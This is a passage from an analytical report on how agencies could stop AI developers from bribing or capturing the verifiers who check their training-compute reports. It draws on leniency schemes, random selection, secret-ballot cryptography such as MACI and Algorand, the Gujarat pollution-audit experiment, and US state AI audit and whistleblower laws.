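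Under the Traitor's contract, a provider has to report before the deadline for submitting answers. A compute agency could accept confessions for much longer, because anyone with the saved states can replay a segment years later to check whether it is false. The agency would have to keep the records and hold the deposits for as long as the offer lasted.

Immunity could also change who bears the punishment. In Polinsky and Shavell's condition for stopping bribery, only the sum of the two fines matters. Moving $5 million of the penalty from the verifier to the developer has no effect by itself, because the developer can offer a smaller bribe. The shift helps only if a verifier with less to fear is more likely to come forward, which would raise q, or if the developer can afford a larger fine than the verifier can.

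Unconditional immunity for verifiers would be a mistake. A verifier that took a bribe and stayed silent would have nothing to lose, so the smallest bribe it would accept would fall to almost zero. Immunity should therefore depend on reporting the bribe before anyone else exposes it.

The agency could offer leniency to the developer too. Once the developer has filed a false report, it may be willing to pay as much in bribes as the penalty it hopes to avoid, which could be far more than the $17.3 million it gained. With a $100 million penalty, it could offer each of three verifiers up to $33 million, and the reward for reporting would have to match that. If the developer could confess and pay $30 million instead, it would have no reason to spend more than $30 million on bribes, or $10 million per verifier. The reduced penalty has to stay well above the developer's gain, or cheating and then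 confessing would be a cheap way to obtain a hidden run.

### False accusations and traps

Replaying a segment of training can show whether the developer's report of it is false, but not whether the developer offered a verifier a bribe. If an agency paid large rewards for accusations of bribery alone, a verifier could invent one, and a rival company might pay it to do so. The agency could instead pay the full reward only when a recheck finds a false report, and a much smaller sum for evidence of an offer. But then a verifier that refused a bribe would receive at most the smaller sum if the developer withdrew its report before a recheck.

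Rewards can also encourage people to create the offence they expose. A provider could propose colluding, persuade its partner to sign first as ringleader, and then collect the reward under the Traitor's contract. The rational providers in Dong and colleagues' model would see the trap and refuse, but an inexperienced engineer might agree, and the agency would then be paying the person who corrupted her.

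Agencies can send fake bribers to catch verifiers that accept bribes. Suppose a fifth of all offers are fake, a verifier that accepts a fake offer loses L and has to return the money, and real offers still carry a 10% chance of exposure. The L needed to deter a $5.8 million bribe would fall from $58 million to about $16.5 million, or to about $5.2 million if half the offers were fake. Real offers are probably rare, so a few fake ones each year might be enough to reach that proportion.

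Officials who offer fake bribes may push people into accepting offers they would otherwise never have considered. A developer could also prove its offer was real, for example by showing the verifier a saved state that matches one of its published hashes before the agency has access to that state. A fake briber couldn't do this without the developer's help.

### Whistleblower protection in AI law

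The people best placed to expose a hidden run probably work for the developer. An engineer who knows that 400 segments are fictitious may want to tell the agency but fear losing her job. Protection from retaliation removes some of that fear, but even if she risked nothing by reporting, she would still make more money by taking a $300,000 bribe to stay silent.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. CEB's *Where Whistleblower Protections Fit Within California’s TFAIA* (2026) describes it as the state's first statute aimed at high-risk AI models and the organisations that build and deploy them. The law protects employees against retaliation and provides for civil penalties, according to Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025). It covers models that take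 more than 10²⁶ operations to train, fine-tune or modify. Neither run in the worked case is that large. The developer's 10,000 chips would need about 289 days to reach the threshold.

METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, explains that most of the law's obligations also apply only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. METR lists whistleblower protections among the provisions of the frontier AI laws it summarises, which include the European Union's AI Act.

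An older California statute, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, may matter more to the engineer. It protects workers who report violations of any law or regulation to the government or within their company. LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* calls it the most important existing protection for employees of frontier AI companies. The statute would probably cover the engineer if the law required her employer to report its compute truthfully. It doesn't cover someone who discloses a serious danger that breaks no law. LawAI also warns that companies can neutralise whistleblower statutes through the agreements they require employees to sign.

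A proposed federal law, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would fill part of this gap. According to Tech Policy Press' *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right on Its First Try*, it would shield an employee who warns of a serious and clearly identified threat to the public or to national security, even if nobody has broken a law. It was still a bill in July 2026, when Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) proposed amendments in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* and warned that the bill could leave out evaluators whom companies hire to test frontier models. Outside verifiers of compute reports could be left out too, even though they are the people a developer is most likely to try to bribe.

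## Random selection, secrecy and reports that cannot be sold

To bribe a verifier, a developer has to know whom to approach, and it will want to know afterwards whether the verifier voted as agreed. An agency can try to withhold this information by choosing verifiers at random, hiding their names until they have voted, or collecting the votes so that no verifier can prove how it voted.

### Drawing the committee by lot

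Suppose N candidates are qualified to check a report, the developer can buy K of them, and the agency draws n at random. The chance that bought members fill at least m seats follows the hypergeometric distribution:

P = Σ C(K, i) × C(N − K, n − i) ÷ C(N, n), summed from i = m to n

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. If the developer can buy 30 of 100 candidates, it gets a majority on a committee of five about 16% of the time. On a committee of 21, where it needs 11 seats, the chance falls to 1.4%.

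If each of the 21 members of the larger committee replayed ten segments, the replays would cost $9.1 million instead of $2.2 million and use about a fifth as much compute as the declared run. Adding members helps only while the developer can buy fewer than half of the candidates. If it can buy 60 of the 100, a larger committee is more likely to have a majority of bought members.

These figures assume that the developer must bribe verifiers before the draw, but an adaptive attacker can wait to see who is selected. Soóki-Tóth and colleagues report that Ethereum's validators learn their duties at least 6.4 minutes ahead, which they consider long enough for software to arrange a bribe. A compute verifier with 100 chips needs 90 days for its replays, which is long enough to arrange a bribe in person. With 10,000 chips, it could finish in under a day using the same number of chip-hours, but few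 organisations have that many chips to spare.

The developer could also promise all 100 candidates, before the draw, that it will pay $6 million to anyone who is selected and votes for the report. It would still pay for at most five votes, so the draw hardly changes the price, but many more people would hear about the offer. If one candidate in 20 would report a bribe, an offer to five people has a 77% chance of staying secret, while an offer to 100 has a 0.6% chance. This higher risk of exposure may be the main benefit of a random draw, and it depends on having a large pool.

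### Who controls the random number

If an agency official generates the random number that picks the committee, the developer can bribe the official. In *SoK*, a survey of ways to generate public random numbers, Choi, Manoj and Bonneau warn that a dishonest central source can publish numbers that look perfectly random but that it can predict.

Deriving the number from data the developer supplies, such as the hash of its saved states, would be worse, because the developer could change a trivial detail in its records and recompute the hash until the draw suited it. If it had bribed 30 candidates, this would take about six attempts for a committee of five and about 71 for a committee of 21.

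A common alternative is for several parties to generate the random number together. Each publishes a hash of a secret number, then they all reveal their numbers and add them up. The hashes prevent anyone from changing a number after seeing the others. But the last party to reveal can work out the total first and stay silent if it dislikes the result. The others can't distinguish this from a lost connection. If they go ahead without the missing number, the silent party has chosen between two totals. A party that controls the last k contributions can choose among up to 2ᵏ totals. The same weakness lets Ethereum's validators sell influence over its random numbers.

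| Draws to choose from | Chance of a bought majority of five | Chance of a bought majority of 21 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 1.4% |
| 2 | 29% | 2.8% |
| 32 | 99.6% | 36% |

Alpturer, Hope and Weinberg (2026), in *RANDAO Manipulation in the Presence of MEV*, work out when an Ethereum validator profits from withholding its contribution to the random draw. Withholding forfeits the reward for that turn, so the validator compares this loss with the gain from a better draw. They find that the incentive to withhold grows if part of the lost reward passes to the next turn, or if consecutive turns are worth more than the same number taken separately. They also calculate fines for missed turns that make honesty very nearly the best strategy. These fines are heavier towards the end of each period and for consecutive misses.

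In a compute audit, such a fine would have to be large. The last party knows both results before it decides, so it will withhold only when doing so produces a committee with a bought majority. The fine therefore has to exceed the developer's whole gain from winning, which could be close to $17.3 million if that is what the hidden run is worth. The average gain is much smaller, because choosing between two draws instead of accepting one raises the chance of a bought majority by only about 13 percentage points, which is worth $2.3 million. An honest participant with a broken connection would owe the same fine as one who withheld deliberately.

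A delay function is a better answer. It is a calculation that takes a long time however many computers work on it, but anyone can check the result quickly. The parties might have an hour to send in their numbers, and someone would then combine them and run a delay function that takes two hours. Nobody could see the effect of a contribution before the deadline. According to the survey, the result stays unbiased even if only one participant is honest. Somebody has to do the slow calculation, which is inconvenient for a blockchain that needs new random numbers every few minutes, but a compute agency could easily wait a day.

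### Hiding the verifiers until they vote

Algorand is a blockchain designed for an attacker that can corrupt any user at any moment, provided that honest users hold at least two-thirds of the money in the system. Such an attacker could take over a small committee as soon as it learned the members' names. Chen and Micali (2016), in *Algorand*, therefore let users discover privately whether they are on the committee:

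1. The previous block supplies a public random number.
2. Each user signs that number, together with the current round and step, and hashes the signature. Only one valid signature exists for each message, so a user can't keep trying for a better result.
3. The user reads the hash as a fraction between 0 and 1. If it falls below a set limit, the user is on the committee. Nobody else can find this out, because the calculation requires the user's private key.
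4. The user publishes its vote along with the signature, which proves that it was entitled to vote.

By the time the attacker learns who the committee members are, their votes are already spreading through the network. A new committee takes over at each step, so corrupting the old one achieves nothing.

Cryptographers have since applied this idea to joint computations on secret data. Gentry, Halevi and colleagues, in *YOSO* (short for "you only speak once"), keep the identity of each machine hidden until it has sent its only message. The computation no longer needs the machine after that, as *Constant-Round YOSO MPC Without Setup* explains, so an attacker gains nothing by targeting it. However, each group of machines must pass secrets to the next without knowing who its members are, which is difficult. *Nested YOSO MPC* (Abraham, Chouatt and colleagues, 2025) describes significant limitations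 in existing methods, and *SCALES* says the approach takes too many resources to be practical. Compute verifiers could avoid this step, since each only has to file a verdict.

Self-selection works best with large committees, such as Algorand's, which have about 1,500 members. If each of 100 compute verifiers had a 5% chance of selecting itself, the average committee would have five members, but about 12% of committees would have fewer than three. The agency could draw exactly five names and notify them privately, but then someone at the agency would know the names.

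The developer may not need to find the verifiers if they contact it themselves. Wang (2019), in *Another Look at ALGORAND*, points out that an attacker can offer to pay committee members who reveal themselves before they vote. Members prove their right to vote with a signature, which the attacker can check to avoid paying impostors. Wang argues that members have no incentive to keep quiet. They also have no incentive to destroy their signing keys after use, as Algorand requires, because they could sell the keys too.

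Wang assumes that most people will take an attractive offer, while Chen and Micali assume that two-thirds of users, or the users who hold two-thirds of the money, will not. Cryptography can't settle that disagreement. Secrecy protects verifiers who don't want the developer to find them. It makes threats harder to deliver, and it may protect an engineer who would accept a bribe if approached directly but would never seek one.

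Keeping the verifier's identity secret during an audit would take some care. The verifier needs the saved states, the training data and the code. If the developer sends them directly, it learns who the verifier is, so the agency would have to pass them on. Even then, a 90-day job on 100 chips is hard to hide from the company that rents out the chips, which may also be the developer's supplier.

Wang and colleagues hide even more in their scheme for checking a language model's answers, in which machines cannot distinguish checks from ordinary work. An agency could do something similar by sending a segment to a cloud company as a routine training job and comparing the end state itself. The company couldn't sell its vote if it didn't know it was auditing anyone. However, it could discover the audit by hashing the starting state and finding a match among the developer's published hashes. The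 agency would have to keep those hashes private, and marks the developer might have left in the saved states could still reveal the audit.

### Votes that leave no proof

A conditional bribe works best when the verifier can prove that it lied. Researchers in electronic voting have long tried to prevent this kind of proof. *Secrecy and Verifiability* (2026) defines a voting system as receipt-free if voters cannot prove to anyone else how they voted. Voters can then take a bribe and still vote as they like. *Public Evidence from Secret Ballots* (2017) requires this to hold even if voters work with the vote buyer and break the rules to try to produce a proof, which a bribed verifier would also have good reason to do.

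Coercion resistance is a stronger property. Juels, Catalano and Jakobsson (2005), in *Coercion-Resistant Electronic Elections*, define it as making it infeasible for an attacker to tell whether a voter obeyed, even if the attacker can demand that she vote a certain way, abstain or hand over her keys. They describe attacks that can succeed against a system that is only receipt-free. In a compute audit, the developer could:

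- pay a verifier not to vote, then check the list of who did;
- buy a verifier's signing key and vote in its place;
- make a verifier submit randomly composed ballot material, so that its vote is as likely to help the developer as to hurt it.

Their defence lets a voter give an attacker a fake credential. Each voter receives a secret code at registration and includes it, encrypted, with her ballot. The officials check the encrypted codes against an encrypted list without learning whose they are, and discard ballots with codes that aren't on it. A voter under pressure can give the attacker an invented code to use, and vote later with the real one.

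This requires private registration and a way to vote without revealing who has voted. The officials' workload grows with the square of the number of voters, which limits the scheme to small elections but is manageable for a committee of five. However, the attacker can see how many ballots carried invalid codes, and with so few voters, if it coerced one verifier and finds one invalid ballot, it can guess that the invalid code was that verifier's. Someone would have to add dummy ballots to every vote to hide the real number of invalid ballots.

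Buterin proposed a way to cancel a sold vote in *Minimal anti-collusion infrastructure*, a post on an Ethereum research forum. The system, usually called MACI, relies on a coordinator:

1. Each participant registers a public key.
2. While voting is open, participants post encrypted messages on a blockchain. Each message contains either a vote or a replacement key, and the participant signs it with its current key. Only the coordinator can read the messages.
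3. The coordinator processes the messages in order and ignores any that a participant signed with a key it had already replaced.
4. The coordinator publishes the result with a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that it followed the rules without revealing what any message contained.

Suppose a verifier accepts a bribe to approve the false report in the worked case. It replaces its key, then uses the old key to vote for the report and shows that message to the developer. The message is genuine and anyone can find it on the blockchain, but the coordinator ignores it. The verifier then votes honestly with its new key. Because the developer can't read the earlier messages, it can't tell that the vote it bought doesn't count.

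The verifier could sell the key itself. To deter this, Buterin would have each participant put down a deposit that anyone holding its key can take. The buyer would also have to race the seller to replace the key. A commenter in the forum discussion pointed out that whoever posts the first message can prove that it sent no earlier key change, and so can sell its vote. Buterin suggested having everyone's software replace their keys as soon as voting opens. The same commenter noted that a briber doesn't need to know which voters kept the bargain. If it knows that one of two did, it can pay each of them half the price of a vote and still get one vote for the full price.

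The coordinator can read every vote, so the scheme works only if the coordinator is honest. According to MACI's documentation, a dishonest coordinator can't censor votes or tamper with the result. In the worked case, it couldn't turn a rejection into an acceptance, but it could sell the developer a list of how each verifier voted. The developer would then know which bribes to pay. Buterin's best suggestion is to divide the role among several parties so that none of them can read the votes alone.

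### Keys that their owners never see

A verifier can cancel a sold vote only if it controls its own key, and trusted hardware can take that control away. Such hardware runs a program that even the hardware's owner can't alter, and it can prove to outsiders which program it is running. If the hardware creates the verifier's key and never releases it, the program can restrict what the key signs. The verifier can then assure a briber that it could not have secretly replaced the key, so it can sell its vote again.

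*Open Problems in DAOs* (2023), which covers blockchain organisations whose members vote on decisions, warns that vote-buying schemes built on trusted hardware defeat MACI and similar systems, and describes effective countermeasures as an open problem. *Liquefaction* (2024) adds that the definitions of coercion resistance in the voting literature don't cover keys held in trusted hardware.

One proposed response is to make voters prove that they have complete knowledge of their keys. *DAO Decentralization* (2023) describes this as a proof that someone has revealed, or could have revealed, the whole key to an eavesdropper. If hardware allowed this, a briber could no longer be sure that the hardware alone controls the key.

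Buterin suggested a version that people can carry out in person. The verifier splits its key into two random numbers that add up to it, puts them in separate envelopes and publishes a fingerprint of each number. An official opens one envelope, checks the number against its fingerprint, and checks that the two fingerprints combine to give the verifier's public key. The official learns nothing useful from one number. A verifier that doesn't know its key can prepare only one of the two envelopes correctly, so it has a 50% chance of being caught. After ten rounds with new numbers, its chance of passing them all would be about 0.1%.

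A compute agency might not need cryptographic tools like MACI, which Buterin designed for online votes that have to be cheap to repeat. An agency that spends millions of dollars on an audit can afford to bring five people together in a room, without their phones, to vote on paper.

### What the result gives away

Even when votes are perfectly secret, a unanimous result reveals how everyone voted, as Jamroga, Roenne and colleagues (2019) point out in *Risk-Limiting Tallies*. Unanimity is unusual in a political election but normal in a compute audit, because honest verifiers who replay the same segments should agree. The developer can therefore learn from a 5–0 acceptance or rejection whether the verifiers it paid voted as agreed.

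*B-Privacy* (Breckenridge, Vilardell and colleagues, 2025) measures how much a published result helps a briber, using the smallest total bribe that buys the desired outcome with a given probability. It finds that in blockchain organisations, where votes carry different weights, exact totals would often reveal individual votes even if the ballots were secret. For example, if one voter has a weight of 1.2 and everyone else has a weight of 1, that voter chose the side whose total ends in .2.

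Publishing only the winner protects voters best, but it hides the margin and the turnout, which people may need to see to trust the result. As a compromise, Breckenridge and colleagues add random noise to the totals and correct the announced winner if the noise would have changed it. This made bribery about four times as expensive where changing the outcome took at least five voters, but helped much less where a few large voters dominated. In a committee of five verifiers, three can decide a vote, so noise is unlikely to help much.

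Jamroga and colleagues propose opening ballots in random order and stopping once the winner is clear enough. With five ballots, the agency could stop as soon as three agreed and leave the rest sealed.

Hiding the vote split would raise the developer's costs in the worked case, where a verifier's chance of exposure is 0.1 after a unanimous false vote and 0.3 after a 3–2 vote. If the agency publishes the split, the developer can promise to pay all five verifiers if the vote is 5–0. That costs about 0.5L in total, where L is what each verifier would lose if exposed. If the agency publishes only the verdict, this deal fails because the developer cannot check that the vote was unanimous. A verifier that expects the other four to accept the report can vote honestly, avoid the risk of a penalty and still collect its bribe.

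The developer can still bribe exactly three verifiers by promising to pay them if the committee accepts the report. Each of the three knows that its vote is decisive, and acceptance proves to the developer that all three voted as promised. These bribes cost about 0.9L, and the loss needed to deter them falls from $35 million per verifier to $19 million. That reduction depends on someone at the agency seeing how the votes split and investigating 3–2 votes, without selling that information to the developer.

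### Penalties for secret votes

If nobody can tell which verifier cast a false vote, nobody can take that verifier's deposit. The developer could then promise each verifier a small payment if the report was accepted, and a rational verifier would have no reason to vote honestly. In Wang and colleagues' scheme, by contrast, participants sign their messages so that others can trace any misconduct. But a briber would also ask to see those signatures, as proof that a verifier had done what it was paid to do.

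If the agency fined all five verifiers whenever an accepted report later proved false, honest members who had voted against the report would lose their deposits too. Few firms would risk tens of millions of dollars on their colleagues' honesty.

The coordinator would do better to keep a sealed record of who voted which way and open it only after a later replay had shown that the report was false. Buterin rejects voting systems that reveal votes after a delay because a patient briber can wait, but in this scheme the briber would see the votes only if the fraud had already failed. A verifier could prove to the briber that it had lied only when it was about to lose its deposit. However, the scheme gives the coordinator even more to sell, since it holds both the votes and the evidence needed to punish false ones.

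### A pool of eight

Few organisations could replay part of a frontier training run. Many companies can rent 100 suitable chips, but a verifier also has to make the developer's training code work on them and keep the developer's data and model weights safe. Rival developers and large cloud companies are best able to do that.

Suppose only eight verifiers qualify. If the developer has bribed three of them, there is an 18% chance that all three are selected for a committee of five, giving it a majority. If it has bribed four, its chance of a majority is 50%. Keeping the committee members' names secret achieves little, because each candidate has a 63% chance of being selected. If one candidate in 20 would report a bribe, there is about a two-thirds chance that nobody would report an offer made to all eight.

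Protecting the developer's secrets can shrink the pool further. The developer has good reason to object to rivals seeing its weights, but if the agency excludes rivals, many of the remaining candidates may depend on the developer for business.

An agency could enlarge the pool by bringing the verifiers to the data. Individual engineers could run the replays on an isolated cluster like the one Shavit proposes and leave with only their verdicts. The agency could draw the engineers from a list of several hundred. The developer might then try to bribe whoever runs the cluster or decides which engineers go on the list.

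## Who appoints and pays the verifier

A developer that chooses its own verifier may not need to bribe it, because the verifier knows that a favourable report will bring more work and that an unfavourable one may send the developer to another verifier. This arrangement is legal in most industries, and neither side has to hide it.

Suppose the developer in the worked case submits four reports a year and keeps the same verifier for five years. The verifier is paid $475,000 for each of the 20 audits, or $9.5 million in total. A verifier that skips the replays keeps almost all of this as profit, which it could lose if it starts rejecting reports. By comparison, a 10% chance of losing a $58 million deposit costs a verifier $5.8 million on average. A verifier that does the replays makes only $864,000 from the same contract, so the developer has less influence over it than over one that skips them.

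### The Gujarat audit experiment

The best evidence on this problem comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment that the researchers ran with the state's pollution regulator. Since 1996, plants there with high pollution potential have had to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant in the study normally hired and paid a private firm, which visited three times a year, measured pollutants in the plant's air and water, and reported to both the plant and the regulator.

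Gujarat already had rules against dishonest auditors. Audit teams needed a new certificate every two years and could audit at most 15 plants a year. A firm could audit the same plant for no more than three years in a row, and could lose its certificate for filing inaccurate reports. But plants that chose their own auditors paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, while the work cost roughly 40,000 rupees at a typical textile plant. The low price suggests that auditors often skipped some measurements.

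The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. For a random half of them, the researchers changed the system in four ways:

1. They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
3. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within two weeks. These colleges never audited the plants in the study themselves.
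4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the repeat readings. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The other plants kept hiring their own auditors. Late in the second year, the colleges repeated readings at some of those plants too, without warning the auditors, which gave the researchers independent measurements for both groups.

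Auditors hired by the plants they audited reported about 85% of readings as within the legal limit, but the repeat readings put the true figure at 56%. For particulate matter in boiler smoke, 73% of reported readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of repeat readings. Auditors seem to have invented numbers that would pass without attracting attention.

The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some remained, since 39% of the reported particulate readings were still just below the limit, compared with 14% of the repeat readings.

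Some firms audited plants in both groups at the same time. The same firm was about 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant at a plant the researchers had assigned to it than at a plant that had hired it. Differences in skill or character between firms can't explain this gap. It suggests that an auditor's qualifications matter less than who chooses and checks the auditor.

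Plants under the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than the comparison group's, mainly because they released less water pollution. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the difference. Capping the most extreme 0.5% of readings reduces the estimate to 0.14, although the researchers give good reasons to think those readings were genuine.

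The share of readings within the limit hardly changed, because the worst polluters, which had the most to fear from an honest report, made most of the reductions. The regulator threatened to close a plant or had its utilities cut off in over 70% of cases where the regulator's own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit. It did so in less than 10% of cases where they found less than 1.5 times the limit. Honest verification of compute reports would deter hidden runs only if the agency acted on the results.

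### What the design cannot separate

The researchers introduced random assignment, central payment and rechecks together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. They had too few plants to test each part separately, and they argue that some parts would fail alone. Without rechecks, a plant could undo the effect of higher pay with a side payment. Auditors would still benefit from a reputation for leniency if they weren't randomly assigned. Random assignment would achieve little if the fee didn't cover the cost of the work.

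The evidence on the separate parts is weaker. Reported pollution in the reformed group jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when accuracy began to affect pay, while the comparison group showed no such jump. However, something else could have changed at the same time, and the estimate depends on how the researchers model the trend before and after. When auditors had recently had a reading rechecked, they also reported more accurately at plants that had hired them, which suggests that they feared more rechecks.

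Higher pay probably did little by itself. Duflo and colleagues cite a study of hospital purchasing in Buenos Aires that found higher wages reduced corruption only when audits were reasonably likely.

The experiment lasted only two years, and the researchers warn that the colleges doing the rechecks might eventually collude with the auditors. About three plants in ten filed no report in a given year, and there are signs that especially dirty plants in the comparison group were among them. Similarly, a developer that fears an honest verifier might not declare all of its chips.

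None of the plants had more than about $2 million in capital, so none could have offered an auditor the $5.8 million that the developer in the worked case can afford for each of three votes. The experiment provides good evidence that an auditor's ordinary dependence on its client corrupts reports, but it is much less informative about very large secret bribes.

### Applying the package to compute reports

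A compute agency could assign verifiers by lot, collect a levy from developers and pay each verifier a fixed $475,000. After the committee voted, the agency would choose two of the ten sampled segments at random and replay them itself. In the worked case, there is a 64% chance (1 − 0.6²) that at least one of the two is false. Raising the chance of exposing a false vote from 10% to 64% would cut the loss needed to deter each verifier from $58 million to about $9 million. The two replays would cost $86,400 and test all five verdicts, because every verifier checks the same segments.

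This works less well for small frauds. If only 50 of the 1,000 segments were false, the two replays would have about a 10% chance of including one. The agency's own staff would also have to be honest.

A single failed recheck is much stronger evidence of a lying or careless verifier in AI training than in pollution auditing, because replaying a training segment should give nearly the same result every time. A plant's emissions vary from day to day, so two readings may differ even if the auditor was honest and careful. Duflo and colleagues therefore scored each auditor on the average difference.

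The agency should also watch what verifiers charge. Auditors in Gujarat were selling audits for about 60% of what the work cost. If a verifier offered to check a report for $260,000 when the replays cost $432,000, the agency would have good reason to think the verifier wasn't running them. A fixed fee removes this warning sign, which makes the rechecks more important.

Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning an auditor for more than a year when the auditor needs time to learn a client's books. Compute verifiers may likewise need time to get a developer's training code working on their own chips. But a longer assignment gives the developer more time to win the verifier over.

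### Keeping the verifier's price uncertain

Random assignment stops a developer from choosing a lenient verifier, but the developer can still try to bribe whichever one it gets. *Making Corruption Harder* (Ortner and Chassang, 2018) examines whether an authority can prevent bribery by hiding how large the bribe would have to be. In its model of a criminal investigation, the suspect can bribe the investigator to destroy evidence. The authority sets each investigator's incentives at random and reveals them only to that investigator, so the suspect can't be sure what the investigator would lose by taking a bribe.

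Suppose a developer gains $17.3 million if the inspector who counts its chips takes a bribe, and loses the same amount if the inspector refuses and reports the fraud. If every inspector has the same incentives, the agency has to offer bonuses large enough that taking a bribe would cost each inspector $17.3 million on average.

Suppose that only half the inspectors have such a bonus, the rest have none, and the developer doesn't know which are which. A small bribe works half the time, so the developer can't expect to gain from offering one. A bribe of $17.3 million always works but leaves no profit. The agency therefore deters bribery with half as many bonuses. If it used bonuses of many sizes, the average loss it had to create could fall to about $5.3 million.

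An inspector without a bonus would want the developer to know he has none, and could prove it by showing his contract. The agency would therefore have to tell each inspector whether he has a bonus without giving him a way to prove it to anyone else.

Ortner and Chassang also find that random incentives aren't always the best policy. Whether they are depends on what private information already exists, which the authority can't observe. For example, developers may already be unsure which inspectors have a conscience. Ortner and Chassang propose a way to evaluate random incentives using only unverified reports.

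### Audit rules in AI law

In July 2026, Illinois became the third US state, after California and New York, to impose safety and reporting duties on large AI developers. It went further than the other two by requiring a yearly audit by an independent third party (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires these audits from 2028 for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations.

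The developer chooses and pays the auditor. The Act bars either from having a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't make the fee depend on the result. But the fee rule doesn't cover the prospect of being rehired, and the developer can hire a different firm each year. The Act has no rule on when a developer may dismiss an auditor.

| | Gujarat before the experiment | Gujarat under the new system | Illinois |
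|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | The plant | Researchers, at random | The developer |
| Who pays | The plant | A central fund | The developer |
| May pay depend on the findings? | Plants could do this in practice | Only on their accuracy | No |
| Can the client switch auditors? | Yes | No | Yes, at least each year |
| Limit on consecutive years | Three | Researchers made the assignments | None |
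| Rechecks of the auditor's work | Very little oversight | A random 20% of readings | None required |

The old Gujarat system, which produced many false readings, was stricter than the Illinois Act in some ways. It required auditors to hold certificates and to give up a client after three years. The Illinois Act requires only that an auditor be competent, follow accepted auditing standards and have experience working with people who understand the safety of advanced models. Its ban on fees that depend on the result is an improvement, but the auditor still depends on the developer for future business.

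Compute figures don't appear to be part of the audit. The auditor checks whether the developer has followed the rules on safety frameworks, risk assessments and published reports. The Act mentions computing power only to define which models and developers it covers. Large developers must also file disclosure statements from January 2027, but these only have to list names, addresses, owners and contacts. A developer that under-reported its compute could therefore appear to fall outside the law, and would have no auditor to catch it. The developer in the worked case is below the threshold even if it reports honestly.

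The auditor can see all the materials it reasonably needs, but the developer may require it to read them on site and forbid notes or copies. These restrictions protect trade secrets, but they would make it hard for anyone else to recheck the auditor's conclusions. The developer receives the audit report first, then has 30 days to publish a redacted version and send it to the state.

A developer that fails to get the audit done can be fined up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones, and only the state's Attorney General can sue for these penalties, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. The fines are small next to a hidden run worth $17.3 million. The penalty section of the bill that the Illinois General Assembly considered applies only to developers, so punishing an auditor that signed a false report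 would depend on other laws.

The same Illinois bill makes large developers share the cost of administering the law. The state could collect audit fees the same way and assign the auditors itself, although legislators would probably have to amend the Act.

The April 2025 version of California's Assembly Bill 1405 creates an enrolment system for AI auditors and sets minimum standards for audits that other state laws require, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405* (2025). A machine-generated summary of a March 2026 version, in AGORA's *California AB 1405*, adds that the bill prohibits conflicts of interest and has a state agency handle reports of misconduct. Enrolment could give auditors something to lose if the agency can remove them from the register. But a register alone doesn't determine who picks or pays an auditor, or whether the auditor examines compute figures.

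A separate California bill, SB 813, proposes a state commission to write standards for auditors of AI systems. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, the state had not yet enacted any requirement for independent audits.

Developers can also invite outside evaluators to work inside the company. These evaluators may learn much more than an auditor who visits once a year, but if the arrangement is voluntary, the developer can end it and can decide whether they see its compute records.

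### Verifiers appointed by rival states

Under an agreement between states, each state's rivals can appoint some of the verifiers who inspect it. Suppose a developer in one country tries to bribe a verifier from a rival country. Her government gains if she exposes a hidden training run, so it may reward her for refusing the bribe and prosecute her if she accepts. It may also be willing to pay her more than the developer offers.

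Appointing rivals also makes it harder to bribe a whole group of verifiers. If they all came from one auditing firm, the developer could bribe a senior manager who oversees them all. Verifiers who report to separate governments have no common superior, and each government has reason to watch the others' appointees. Pairing inspectors from rival states would be especially useful for counting chips, because the developer would have to bribe both inspectors to hide 4,000 chips.

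Majority voting can undo this advantage. Suppose the developer's own state appoints two of the five verifiers, a rival appoints two and a neutral country appoints one. The developer's compatriots may approve the false report out of loyalty, so the developer needs to bribe only the neutral verifier. If a false report approved 3–2 has a 30% chance of being exposed, that bribe costs about 0.3L, compared with 0.5L to bribe all five members of an ordinary committee. Letting a single reported mismatch trigger a recheck would be better, because the developer would also have to bribe both of the rival's verifiers.

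Rival states may still have reasons to cooperate in fraud. If two states are both hiding training runs, each can approve the other's false reports without being paid. Inspectors from a third state would make that bargain harder to keep.

The country under inspection may also want to reject individual inspectors, since it has good reason to fear spies. But a right of rejection gives it some control over who checks its developers. Suppose it can bribe 30% of the people on a long list and can reject up to two names for each of five seats. If it uses those rejections to get people it can bribe, its chance of bribing a majority rises from about 16% to 78%.

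### False accusations and demands for secrets

A verifier who is reluctant to help a rival may still report a mismatch in a genuine segment to delay the rival's work. Stopping the developer's 10,000 chips for two weeks would waste about $6.7 million of chip time, even if a recheck later cleared the developer. An international agency could fine the verifier for a false accusation, but her government might pay the fine.

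Another verifier could test some accusations by replaying the disputed segment of training, if the developer had committed to its saved states in advance. It would be harder to test a claim that guards had turned an inspector away from a building, or that the building contained undeclared chips, because a replay couldn't settle either one.

Verifiers could also use inspections to steal secrets. Replaying a segment requires the saved model, the training data and the code, which are what a competitor would most want. A verifier who asks for extra segments may be doing careful work or spying, and the developer can call any inconvenient request espionage. Running the replays on an isolated cluster would reduce the risk of theft, but if verifiers could take away only their verdicts, an honest one who found fraud would have little evidence to show anyone else.

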